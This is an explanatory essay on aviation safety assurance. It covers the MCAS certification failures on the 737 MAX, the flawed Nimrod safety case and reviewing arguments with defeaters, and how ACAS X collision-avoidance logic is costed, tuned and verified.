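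The table shows how far one activation would move the stabiliser under each limit, assuming 0.27 degrees a second in both cases.

| Time until the pilot uses the trim | 0.6° limit | 2.5° limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (Boeing's assumption) | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 8 seconds (Lion Air captain, second activation) | 0.6° | 2.2° |
| 10 seconds (Lion Air captain, first activation) | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the old limit, MCAS stopped by itself after just over two seconds, so the stabilizer moved the same amount however quickly the pilot reacted. The new limit made the outcome depend on the pilot's reaction time, and the assumption about that time had the least evidence behind it.

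Boeing reconsidered the hazard and left its rating at "major", reasoning that high speed was still the more dangerous case and that the limit at that speed had barely changed. This is plausible for a single activation, because the same stabiliser movement has more effect at high speed, but it does not cover repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed those too, and judged them no worse than a single activation because the pilot would restore the trim each time.

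It is unclear how much of this Boeing tested. KNKT records Boeing's account of a low-speed simulator test at the maximum limit, in which Boeing rated the hazard as minor, but concludes elsewhere that no simulator test reached that limit of 2.5 degrees. The formal safety assessment covered the software requirements only up to Revision C, which applied only at high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the aircraft was certified with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

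A separate Boeing analysis of combined failures might have caught the problem. It covered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. Because Boeing already rated that combination catastrophic, the most severe category, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing also never used the analysis to examine what a single faulty sensor could now do.

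### What Boeing told the FAA

According to KNKT, Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the wider speed range and the 2.5-degree limit, and sent the agency an updated system description. But Boeing did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that disconnected groups had received information about MCAS in fragments. Even an FAA engineer who read the certification documents would not have learned which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing submitted its summary of the hazards when the FAA was about to authorise official flight tests, too late to influence the design.

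Also in March 2016, Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual. It argued that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures would deal with any failure. The FAA agreed, but nobody recorded the reasoning in the minutes. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of MCAS. Boeing was relying on pilots to correct an MCAS failure within seconds, although they did not know the system existed.

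Foreign authorities had a chance to check the FAA's work. In April 2017, a four-person Indonesian team spent ten days at Boeing, where staff described MCAS during a general introduction to the aircraft. The team raised nine additional requirements, including ones on bilingual placards and the safest place to put a bomb found on board, but none specifically about MCAS.

### What the FAA delegated

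In 2009, the FAA authorised Boeing to choose which of its employees would act for the agency. On the MAX, the FAA initially let them accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans and handed over more as the project went on. It kept the safety documents for MCAS for itself at first, but later delegated those too.

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and was responsible for five families of Boeing aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures also required these employees to try to resolve a problem inside the company before involving FAA experts.

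The review team did not object to delegation, which most aviation authorities use, but it believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have produced a safer design. This is hard to know, since the FAA's engineers would have been working from the same guidance about pilots reacting within four seconds. The team's narrower argument is more convincing. MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the column felt, a use the rules were not written for. If the FAA's technical staff had understood this, they would probably have demanded a formal paper, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

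### A new aircraft on a 1967 certificate

The FAA approved the MAX by amending the type certificate it issued for the first 737 in 1967. Under the changed product rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design must generally meet the latest requirements for whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. It can meet older requirements for the rest, and also where a change is not significant or where meeting the latest ones would add little safety or be impractical.

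The certification review left out the angle-of-attack sensors because they were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, even though their readings affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

Boeing also used the MAX's similarity to the older model to win exceptions from newer rules, including some on cockpit alerts. It argued that differences between the two would confuse pilots. This argument assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the older model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer in the second crash had gone straight to the MAX. When the FAA worried that many small differences might together call for more training, Boeing replied that the agency's guidance did not require anyone to add them up. The FAA accepted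 this in January 2016.

Boeing and the FAA have maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. The international review team agreed that they had followed the changed product rule, but questioned whether the aircraft met several individual requirements. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was at fault. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and accused the FAA of having been captured by the company it regulated. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the review team also warned that meeting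 every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

KNKT spread responsibility more widely. The nine contributing factors it identified include the faulty sensor repair, an incomplete logbook entry by the previous crew, poor coordination between the pilots of flight 610, and the lack of a warning when the two sensors disagreed. The approved design had this alert, but a software error disabled it on aircraft without an optional display. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX entered service, decided it was not a safety problem, and scheduled the correction for the next software update.

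### After the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement to the flight manual. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a permanent fix. In December 2018, the FAA estimated in a risk assessment that MCAS would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The House committee made the estimate public a year later.

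Fifteen crashes over several decades would average one every two or three years, so the FAA was in effect betting that the new instructions would work until the fix arrived. The agency sets the deadline for a correction by comparing the estimated risk in the meantime with an allowable level. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA consider lowering that level to between 10 and 25 per cent of normal after a fatal crash.

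The team also had doubts about relying on instructions. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA had required 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major American airline's 737 when the horn went off, and the crew did not put on their masks.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew switched off the electric trim, as the new instructions required, but could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. The wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. The crew later turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. On 12 March, the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China and the European Union had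 already done so. It grounded the MAX the next day.

The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too far. The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020.

### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It requires the makers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the pilots. They must describe what the system is for and how it can fail, and keep that information up to date as the design changes. These requirements would have covered MCAS, including the increase to 2.5 degrees.

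The Act also limits delegation. The FAA may not delegate findings of compliance or the review of safety assessments for critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. It must approve each person who acts on its behalf inside a manufacturer, and the Act prohibits supervisors from interfering with these people's work. These rules make someone outside the company responsible for questioning the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds, though that person still needs good data on how real crews behave. The Act kept approval by amendment but directed the FAA to work with other countries on revising the rules for changed designs.

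Boeing still has delegated powers under an authorisation that the FAA renewed in 2025 for three years. In September 2025, the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over that job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. But the inspections for these certificates check each aircraft against the approved design, so they would not have revealed a fault in the design itself.

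## The Nimrod safety case and how to check a safety argument

Boeing never updated its formal safety assessment after giving MCAS more power over the stabiliser. Britain's Ministry of Defence did commission a new safety assessment of the whole Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969, but it accepted the results without reading them carefully. The assessment took nearly four years and finished in March 2005. Eighteen months later, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

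The assessment was a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, British industry moved towards safety cases as regulators stopped trying to prescribe a solution for every hazard. An inquiry into the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died, led to a legal requirement for safety cases offshore. The organisation that runs a dangerous operation has to show that it has the risks under control, and others then review its argument.

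### Two working parts in the wrong place

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air. Eleven minutes later, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment containing a duct that carried very hot air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no system to detect or suppress it.

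The manufacturers created this hazard in stages over twenty years. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra cooling unit to it in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave considered a leaking fuel coupling the second most likely explanation, after the overflow. If the overflow was the cause, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve released excess fuel and the duct carried hot air, as their designers intended. An analysis that only estimated how often each part would fail could have missed the danger.

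### Who wrote it and who signed it

BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the Nimrod's design, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

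BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot-air duct, listed as H73, was both open and unclassified. According to the review's executive summary, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

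A rule against signing while a potentially catastrophic hazard is still open would have stopped the handover if someone had counted the open hazards. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, were best placed to notice mistakes in the safety case, but very few of them knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, for turning the safety case into paperwork. That record was evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it looked. The combination of duct, cooling unit and permanent refuelling equipment had existed for only about 16 of those years. The aircraft were also getting older, and the RAF had begun using them much more heavily in the late 1990s.

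The project team was under pressure too. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a target to cut logistics costs by 20 per cent while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for the aircraft. In 1998, a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people. Officials dismissed the warning as "crew-room level, emotive comment".

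Haddon-Cave was confident that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. It would at least have given the ministry the information it needed, but the ministry would still have had to spend money on an aircraft nearing retirement. The ministry had also missed an earlier warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought that rupture should have been a "wake up call".

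### Taking the argument apart

A safety argument consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that links them. A simplified strand of the Nimrod argument looks like this:

- **Claim:** Leaking fuel will not catch fire in the dry bay while the aircraft is cruising.
- **Evidence:** Crews use the hot-air duct only when starting an engine.
- **Reasoning:** Fuel in the bay can ignite only by touching the hot duct, and the duct is not hot when nobody is using it.

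The reasoning holds together, but the evidence is false. Crews routinely used the duct throughout a flight to supply the extra cooling unit.

A defeater is a stated reason why an argument might be wrong. A reviewer of the Nimrod safety case could have written, "Crews may also use the duct in flight." Temperature readings showing a cool duct on ordinary flights would have been enough to dismiss this doubt, but an assurance from the designers would not. The readings would in fact have confirmed the doubt, and the writers would have had to withdraw the claim or propose a change to the aircraft or how crews flew it.

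This is a rebutting defeater because it contradicts part of the argument. An undercutting defeater challenges the support for a statement without contradicting the statement itself. For example, a reviewer who knew nothing about how crews used the duct could still have objected that the description might come from old design papers.

The Military Aviation Authority lists other false statements in the safety case, and each one would have failed a fairly simple check.

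| Statement in the safety case | Possible defeater | What a check would have found |
|---|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fire in the bay | The bay may have no such system | It had none |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Insulation may be missing or damaged | Gaps, bare sections and poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Maintenance records may show more leaks | About one leak a fortnight by 2006 |

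If the estimated leak rate was for a whole aircraft, the RAF would have needed about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night to have one leak a fortnight. If it was for each coupling, the discrepancy would be smaller, because an aircraft has many couplings. The authority calls the estimate far too optimistic in any case.

None of these checks would have uncovered the danger from the overflow valve, because the safety case did not identify the valve as a hazard to the bay. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned about the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", which can conceal a great deal. For example, it can be true even when the list of hazards is incomplete. A reviewer needs to ask what is missing, and for the Nimrod could have found the answer in service records, which already showed that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling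 and re-enter the fuselage further back.

### Building in the search for mistakes

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed making the search for defeaters a standard part of writing a safety case. They also proposed writing counter-cases, which argue against the claims. The aim is to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

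Their method also favours deductive steps, in which the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. "The duct is insulated, so it is probably cool enough" leaves a reviewer little to examine. In a deductive version, the premises would be that intact insulation covers every part of the duct, that such insulation keeps the surface below a certain temperature, and that fuel cannot ignite below that temperature. The reviewer would then know to inspect every part of the duct.

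*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a logic program to analyse arguments written in this way. Software like this can help find gaps in the reasoning, but someone still has to inspect the dry bay.

The writers must show that each defeater is wrong, reduce the problem it describes, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to a case about AI misuse, notes that practitioners must set their own thresholds for confidence, which leaves much to the judgement of the person who decides. The Nimrod project team could also accept a remaining risk, and did so when it rated H73 "tolerable". A written defeater would have made that decision easier for someone else to challenge, but only if that person had read it.

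Safety cases also need suitable claims at the top, which is difficult when a technology is too new for the existing standards. An international working group, together with NASA and the FAA, developed three general claims called the Overarching Properties. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give the exact wording, which amounts to this:

- **Intent:** The specified behaviour is correct and complete, judged against what people actually want from the system.
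- **Correctness:** The system behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** Anything in the system that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The Nimrod's overflow valve would probably have met the correctness property, since it released fuel as its designers intended. It would have failed the intent property, because a complete specification would have required the fuel to stay away from the hot duct. Innocuity covers anything beyond the specification, such as code left over from an earlier product.

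A manufacturer can choose what evidence to offer for each property, so it has more freedom than under a fixed checklist, and the reviewer has more to judge. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide for both manufacturers and reviewers. The main description of the properties, *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), is not official guidance.

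Luettig and colleagues tried the properties on a neural network that uses electrical characteristics to identify lights connected to an aircraft's computers. Mistaking another device for a light could start a fire. The exercise exposed several defeaters in the machine-learning part of the system. This is encouraging, though the example was the researchers' own and no certificate depended on the result.

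### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases encourage the bias that Bloomfield and Rushby want to reduce. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and a regulator who reads the resulting argument may come to see the system the same way. Leveson advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the remedy. She then studied them and, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), opposed making them the basis of American regulation.

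The Nimrod fits her description well. Looking back in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies" but were "invaluable" when used properly. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving frontline crews and maintainers a major role in writing them. He also wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them instead of paying industry to do it. That would remove the contractor's incentive to declare the job finished, but a regulator that helps to write an argument is less independent when judging it.

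Leveson would instead have the regulator prescribe the process. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson argued that a prescribed process avoids confirmation bias because the manufacturer does not choose which information to provide. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why, if the bias was so serious, the civil aviation engineers who make findings for the authority did not suffer from it "in spades".

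The 737 MAX has since made both positions harder to defend. Boeing worked within a prescribed process and still underestimated the danger of MCAS. Any process requires people to make judgements, and those judgements can favour the answer they expect.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms, including the claim that people write safety cases only at the end of development. The Nimrod safety case came more than thirty years after the aircraft entered service, so it is a poor guide to what happens when engineers begin the argument early enough to change the design. A contributor to another thread on the list, *Measurement + Control*, argued that writing down the reasons for believing a system safe helps combat the bias, but conceded that the many cases written after the fact support Leveson's criticism.

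*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) responds to the criticism by asking writers to consider why a system may be unsafe as well as why it may be safe. This should help, but probably not enough on its own. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. So it seems wiser to assume that the writer is biased and have someone else with the time, skill and authority challenge the argument. QinetiQ nominally had this role on the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave found that the company never clarified what the role involved.

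### Do safety cases make anything safer?

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe them as accepted practice in several industries, but cite studies that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a regulatory tool. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) examined what safety experts think of them. Expert opinion can help improve the practice, but it cannot show whether safety cases prevent accidents.

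The alternatives have much the same problem. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether its standards work. Major accidents are too rare for a quick comparison, and industries that use safety cases differ in many other ways from those that do not.

It would be easier to test whether reviewers find mistakes. Researchers could plant errors like those in the Nimrod's safety case and see whether reviewers catch them. They could also ask half the reviewers to write defeaters before deciding, and measure whether this helps. The test would need to include a sceptical reviewer if it is to resemble real regulation. One participant in the 2014 discussion called the existing evidence too weak to be useful, and discounted an earlier experiment partly because nobody in it had played that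 role.

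## Collision avoidance and the cost function of ACAS X

Two airline crews on a collision course have well under a minute to avoid each other. If an aircraft's collision avoidance system tells its pilots to climb or descend, they must do so at once, without reviewing the instruction, even when an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. People therefore have to decide before the flight, when reviewers can spend weeks on a safety case, whether the system's instructions are good enough to obey.

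Today's large airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It locates nearby aircraft using their radio transponders' replies. If it predicts a dangerously close pass, it issues an advisory, a spoken instruction with a vertical speed to aim for. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

### Überlingen

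On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the sequence in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The only controller working in Zurich, whose colleague was resting, noticed the conflict too late. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, and kept descending after TCAS advised them to climb. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after that advisory, and all 71 people on board died.

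The Tupolev's crew had two contradictory instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them. The BFU found that the international regulations on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under American regulations, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict, according to Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. Albright also describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 between two aircraft carrying a total of 677 people, after a trainee controller had contradicted an advisory. The danger was also known in Europe, where Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, was about to advise all crews to follow their advisories when the Überlingen collision happened.

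The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for crews to comply immediately and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid a collision. The agency also argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it. This second argument seems stronger, because even if a pilot has good reasons to overrule an advisory, the other crew is manoeuvring on the assumption that the pilot will obey.

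Following an advisory is only as safe as the logic that produces it, and that logic also failed at Überlingen. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) states that the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev was descending and reversed the Boeing's advisory to a climb. Engineers later changed the logic to handle that situation.

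Changes to TCAS were slow because it consists of a large set of hand-written rules that affect one another. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) admitted in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that some of the rules had been there so long that nobody could say why they were included. TCAS Version 7.1 contained only a few changes, but developing and validating it took nearly six years.

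### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

In 2009, the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its designers do not write rules for when to alert. They put a number on how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out which advisory has the lowest expected cost in each situation. An early version in Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, is simple enough to follow step by step:

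1. The designers describe an encounter with five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they pass, and the advisory now in force. Dividing these into a grid gives 8.7 million possible states.
2. They model how the aircraft move. Vertical speeds vary at random until a pilot responds to an advisory, which takes five seconds for the first one and three for any later one.
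3. They list the possible advisories, such as climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, strengthening that to 2,500, or reversing to a descent.
4. They assign the costs. A near-collision, in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically, costs 1. An alert costs 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthened advisory 0.009. Each second without an alert earns back 0.0001.
5. The computer starts at the moment the aircraft pass, where the cost of each state is obvious, and works backwards one second at a time.
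6. The result is a table of expected costs. On board, the system estimates the current state every second and looks up the cheapest advisory.

The calculation in the fifth step is

$$J_k(s)=\min_a\left[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\right]$$

Here $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $k$ seconds to go, $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of choosing advisory $a$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$. This method, dynamic programming, accounts for every path the two aircraft might follow without listing them all, and it filled the whole table in less than a minute.

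With these costs, one near-collision counts as much as 100 alerts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the figures "somewhat arbitrarily", which did no harm in a research prototype. In an approved system, that ratio determines how much collision risk the designers will accept to spare crews an unnecessary alert.

### The price of a false alert

A made-up example shows how the ratio works. Two aircraft are on a collision course, and the system can alert 30, 20 or 10 seconds before they would meet. In each ten-second interval, there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them turns away and the danger disappears. The chance of a near-collision is 0.1 per cent after an alert at 30 seconds, 1 per cent at 20 seconds and 5 per cent at 10 seconds. A near-collision again has a cost of 1.

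Suppose an alert costs 0.01. At 10 seconds, alerting costs 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, less than the 0.5 expected from doing nothing. At 20 seconds, alerting costs 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Waiting has a 50 per cent chance of leading to an alert at 10 seconds, so it costs half of 0.06, or 0.03, and the system should alert. At 30 seconds, alerting costs 0.011, but waiting costs half of 0.02, or 0.010. The best plan is therefore to wait at 30 seconds and alert at 20 if the danger remains.

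The table repeats the calculation for two other costs. Without any alerts, 125 of the 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision.

| Cost of an alert | When it comes | Alerts per 1,000 encounters | Unnecessary alerts | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 seconds before | 1,000 | 875 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 seconds before | 500 | 375 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds before | 250 | 125 | 12.5 |

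Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found a similar trade-off in simulations based on American radar data, using a version of the logic built to tolerate errors in the motion model. Raising the cost of an alert from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced alerts per million encounters from 963,000 to 831,000 but increased near-collisions from 295 to 2,900, or about one extra near-collision for every 50 alerts avoided. TCAS, the existing system, had 11,300 near-collisions and 929,000 alerts in the same test, so both settings were much safer.

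Alerts can do harm, so the cost function should not assign them a cost close to zero. An unnecessary manoeuvre can bring the aircraft close to a third aircraft, and pilots who receive too many false alerts may stop complying, much as users of coding agents stop reading approval prompts. By one count, more than 80 per cent of TCAS advisories occurred during normal operations.

### Who set the costs

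Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the early tuning for the FAA's TCAS programme office, working with a team from several organisations. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of adjustment over 15 months. After each round, the team simulated the new logic, studied the results and changed the costs.

The first round produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, the system reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The optimisation had worked as designed, but the costs did not reflect how a crew would react to ten contradictory instructions. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite, effectively banning it. By the ninth round, the system produced about two-thirds fewer reversals than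 TCAS, and the estimated collision risk was 59 per cent lower.

The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, which gave it clear grounds for rejecting any version that fell short. In the final round, however, advisories that later had to be strengthened were 6 per cent more common than with TCAS. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the gentlest instruction likely to work and strengthens it if necessary. This seems a sensible trade-off, but it means someone decided to allow an exception to the requirement.

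The next step was to turn the design into international standards, a task for RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. In both bodies, industry and government write the technical standards that guide certification. A group within the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, was to coordinate evaluation and tuning for airspace worldwide.

These committees published less about the new logic than about the old. The TCAS standard sets out the rules and their parameters over 744 pages. The standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, has 489 pages of algorithms, but Stroeve (2025) points out in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that it leaves out the motion model and the cost function. RTCA distributes the finished tables separately, so an outside engineer can test what ACAS Xa does in any encounter, but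 can't learn from the standard how heavily its designers weighted a near-collision against an alert.

Reading the table is little help because it contains millions of numbers. Kochenderfer and colleagues anticipated in their 2010 report that engineers might not understand the optimised logic directly and would need to trust the method that produced it. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) wrote that regulators would "often (and sometimes rightly)" be wary of such systems. To make the table easier to judge, the designers draw maps of the best advisory in different situations. One map had a notch showing that the system delays its alert when the aircraft are at almost the same altitude. The delay surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, but it makes sense because waiting a moment shows which aircraft will end up higher.

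### The simulated sky

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. Collisions are too rare to test a new system by waiting for them, so engineers generate millions of artificial encounters from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. The American model is based on nine months of radar recordings. The team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued advisories.

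Omissions from the designers' models can affect how the system behaves. Early versions of ACAS X issued over a third more advisories than TCAS during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the model used for the optimisation did not include such approaches. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues' 2012 article, the designers had considered these approaches low-risk unless somebody made a mistake. The developers of the version for drones had too few radar recordings to build a model from, so they used encounters between crewed aircraft.

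The timing of alerts also depends on assumptions about pilots. In the simplified version with a fixed five-second response, the table never starts an alert in the last five seconds because the modelled pilot could not react in time, though a real pilot might. Boeing's analysis of MCAS relied on a similar fixed reaction time, but the ACAS X designers replaced theirs with a range of possible delays.

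Stroeve questions the simulations that authorities used to validate ACAS Xa. Analysts simulated each encounter with perfect altitude readings and then added an error to the final distance between the aircraft. But a wrong reading can also change the advisory. In one encounter where only one pilot responded, the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart with perfect readings, yet some runs with errors ended in a near-collision. When Stroeve put altitude errors inside the simulation, the estimated chance of a near-collision in encounters with turns rose by 63 per cent for ACAS Xa and 5.6 per cent for TCAS.

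Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the flawed simulations. That is plausible, although a large percentage increase can be small in absolute terms, and ACAS Xa generally started from a lower risk than TCAS. Either way, an authority should follow the recommendation to test with models other than those used in the tuning, or it will repeat the designers' mistakes.

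In Stroeve's simulations, how pilots responded had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. In one encounter, a slow response led to a near-collision, while ignoring the advisory left 450 feet between the aircraft. So the BFU was right to insist on compliance "without delay", and improving the table cannot make up for crews who hesitate.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

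The unmanned version, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns, and its tables take up 5 gigabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for ACAS Xa. Because this is a lot for certified aircraft computers to store, researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the tables' scores. A network stores the coefficients of a long formula instead of an entry for every state, so it needs much less memory. But it only approximates the tables, so its scores may sometimes favour a different advisory. The ACAS Xu standard of December 2020 still uses tables.

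Testers can try a network on millions of inputs without learning what it does on the inputs in between. *DeepSafe* (2017) argues that a safety-critical network may need a proof that covers every possible input. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program for producing such proofs and tried it on prototype ACAS Xu networks.

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If an analyst knew which units were off (passing on zero), the network would reduce to linear equations. But 100 units can be on or off in $2^{100}$ combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex first solves the linear equations while letting some units temporarily break the rule for what they pass on. It then repairs those units, and splits the problem into separate cases only when repair does not work. This allowed it to handle networks about ten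 times larger than earlier methods could.

To use Reluplex, someone first writes down a property, such as "if an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network never rates 'clear of conflict' as the best option". Reluplex then searches for an input that breaks the property. It either finds one, which gives the engineers a specific fault to examine, or proves that none exists. Such a proof is a much stronger result than any number of successful tests. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that its authors had used Reluplex to verify safety properties of a prototype network.

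The proof covers only the property and the range of inputs that someone wrote down. A network that advised a turn in every situation would satisfy the example above but be useless. The proof also does not cover the sensors that supply the inputs or the remote pilot who acts on the output.

The theory behind Reluplex assumes exact real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. In the usual format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Reluplex itself uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding could in principle affect the proof as well as the network on the aircraft. The danger is greatest where two advisories have almost equal scores, because a tiny error could swap their order. Engineers can guard against this by proving that the right advisory's score is better than every other score by more than the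 largest possible rounding error.

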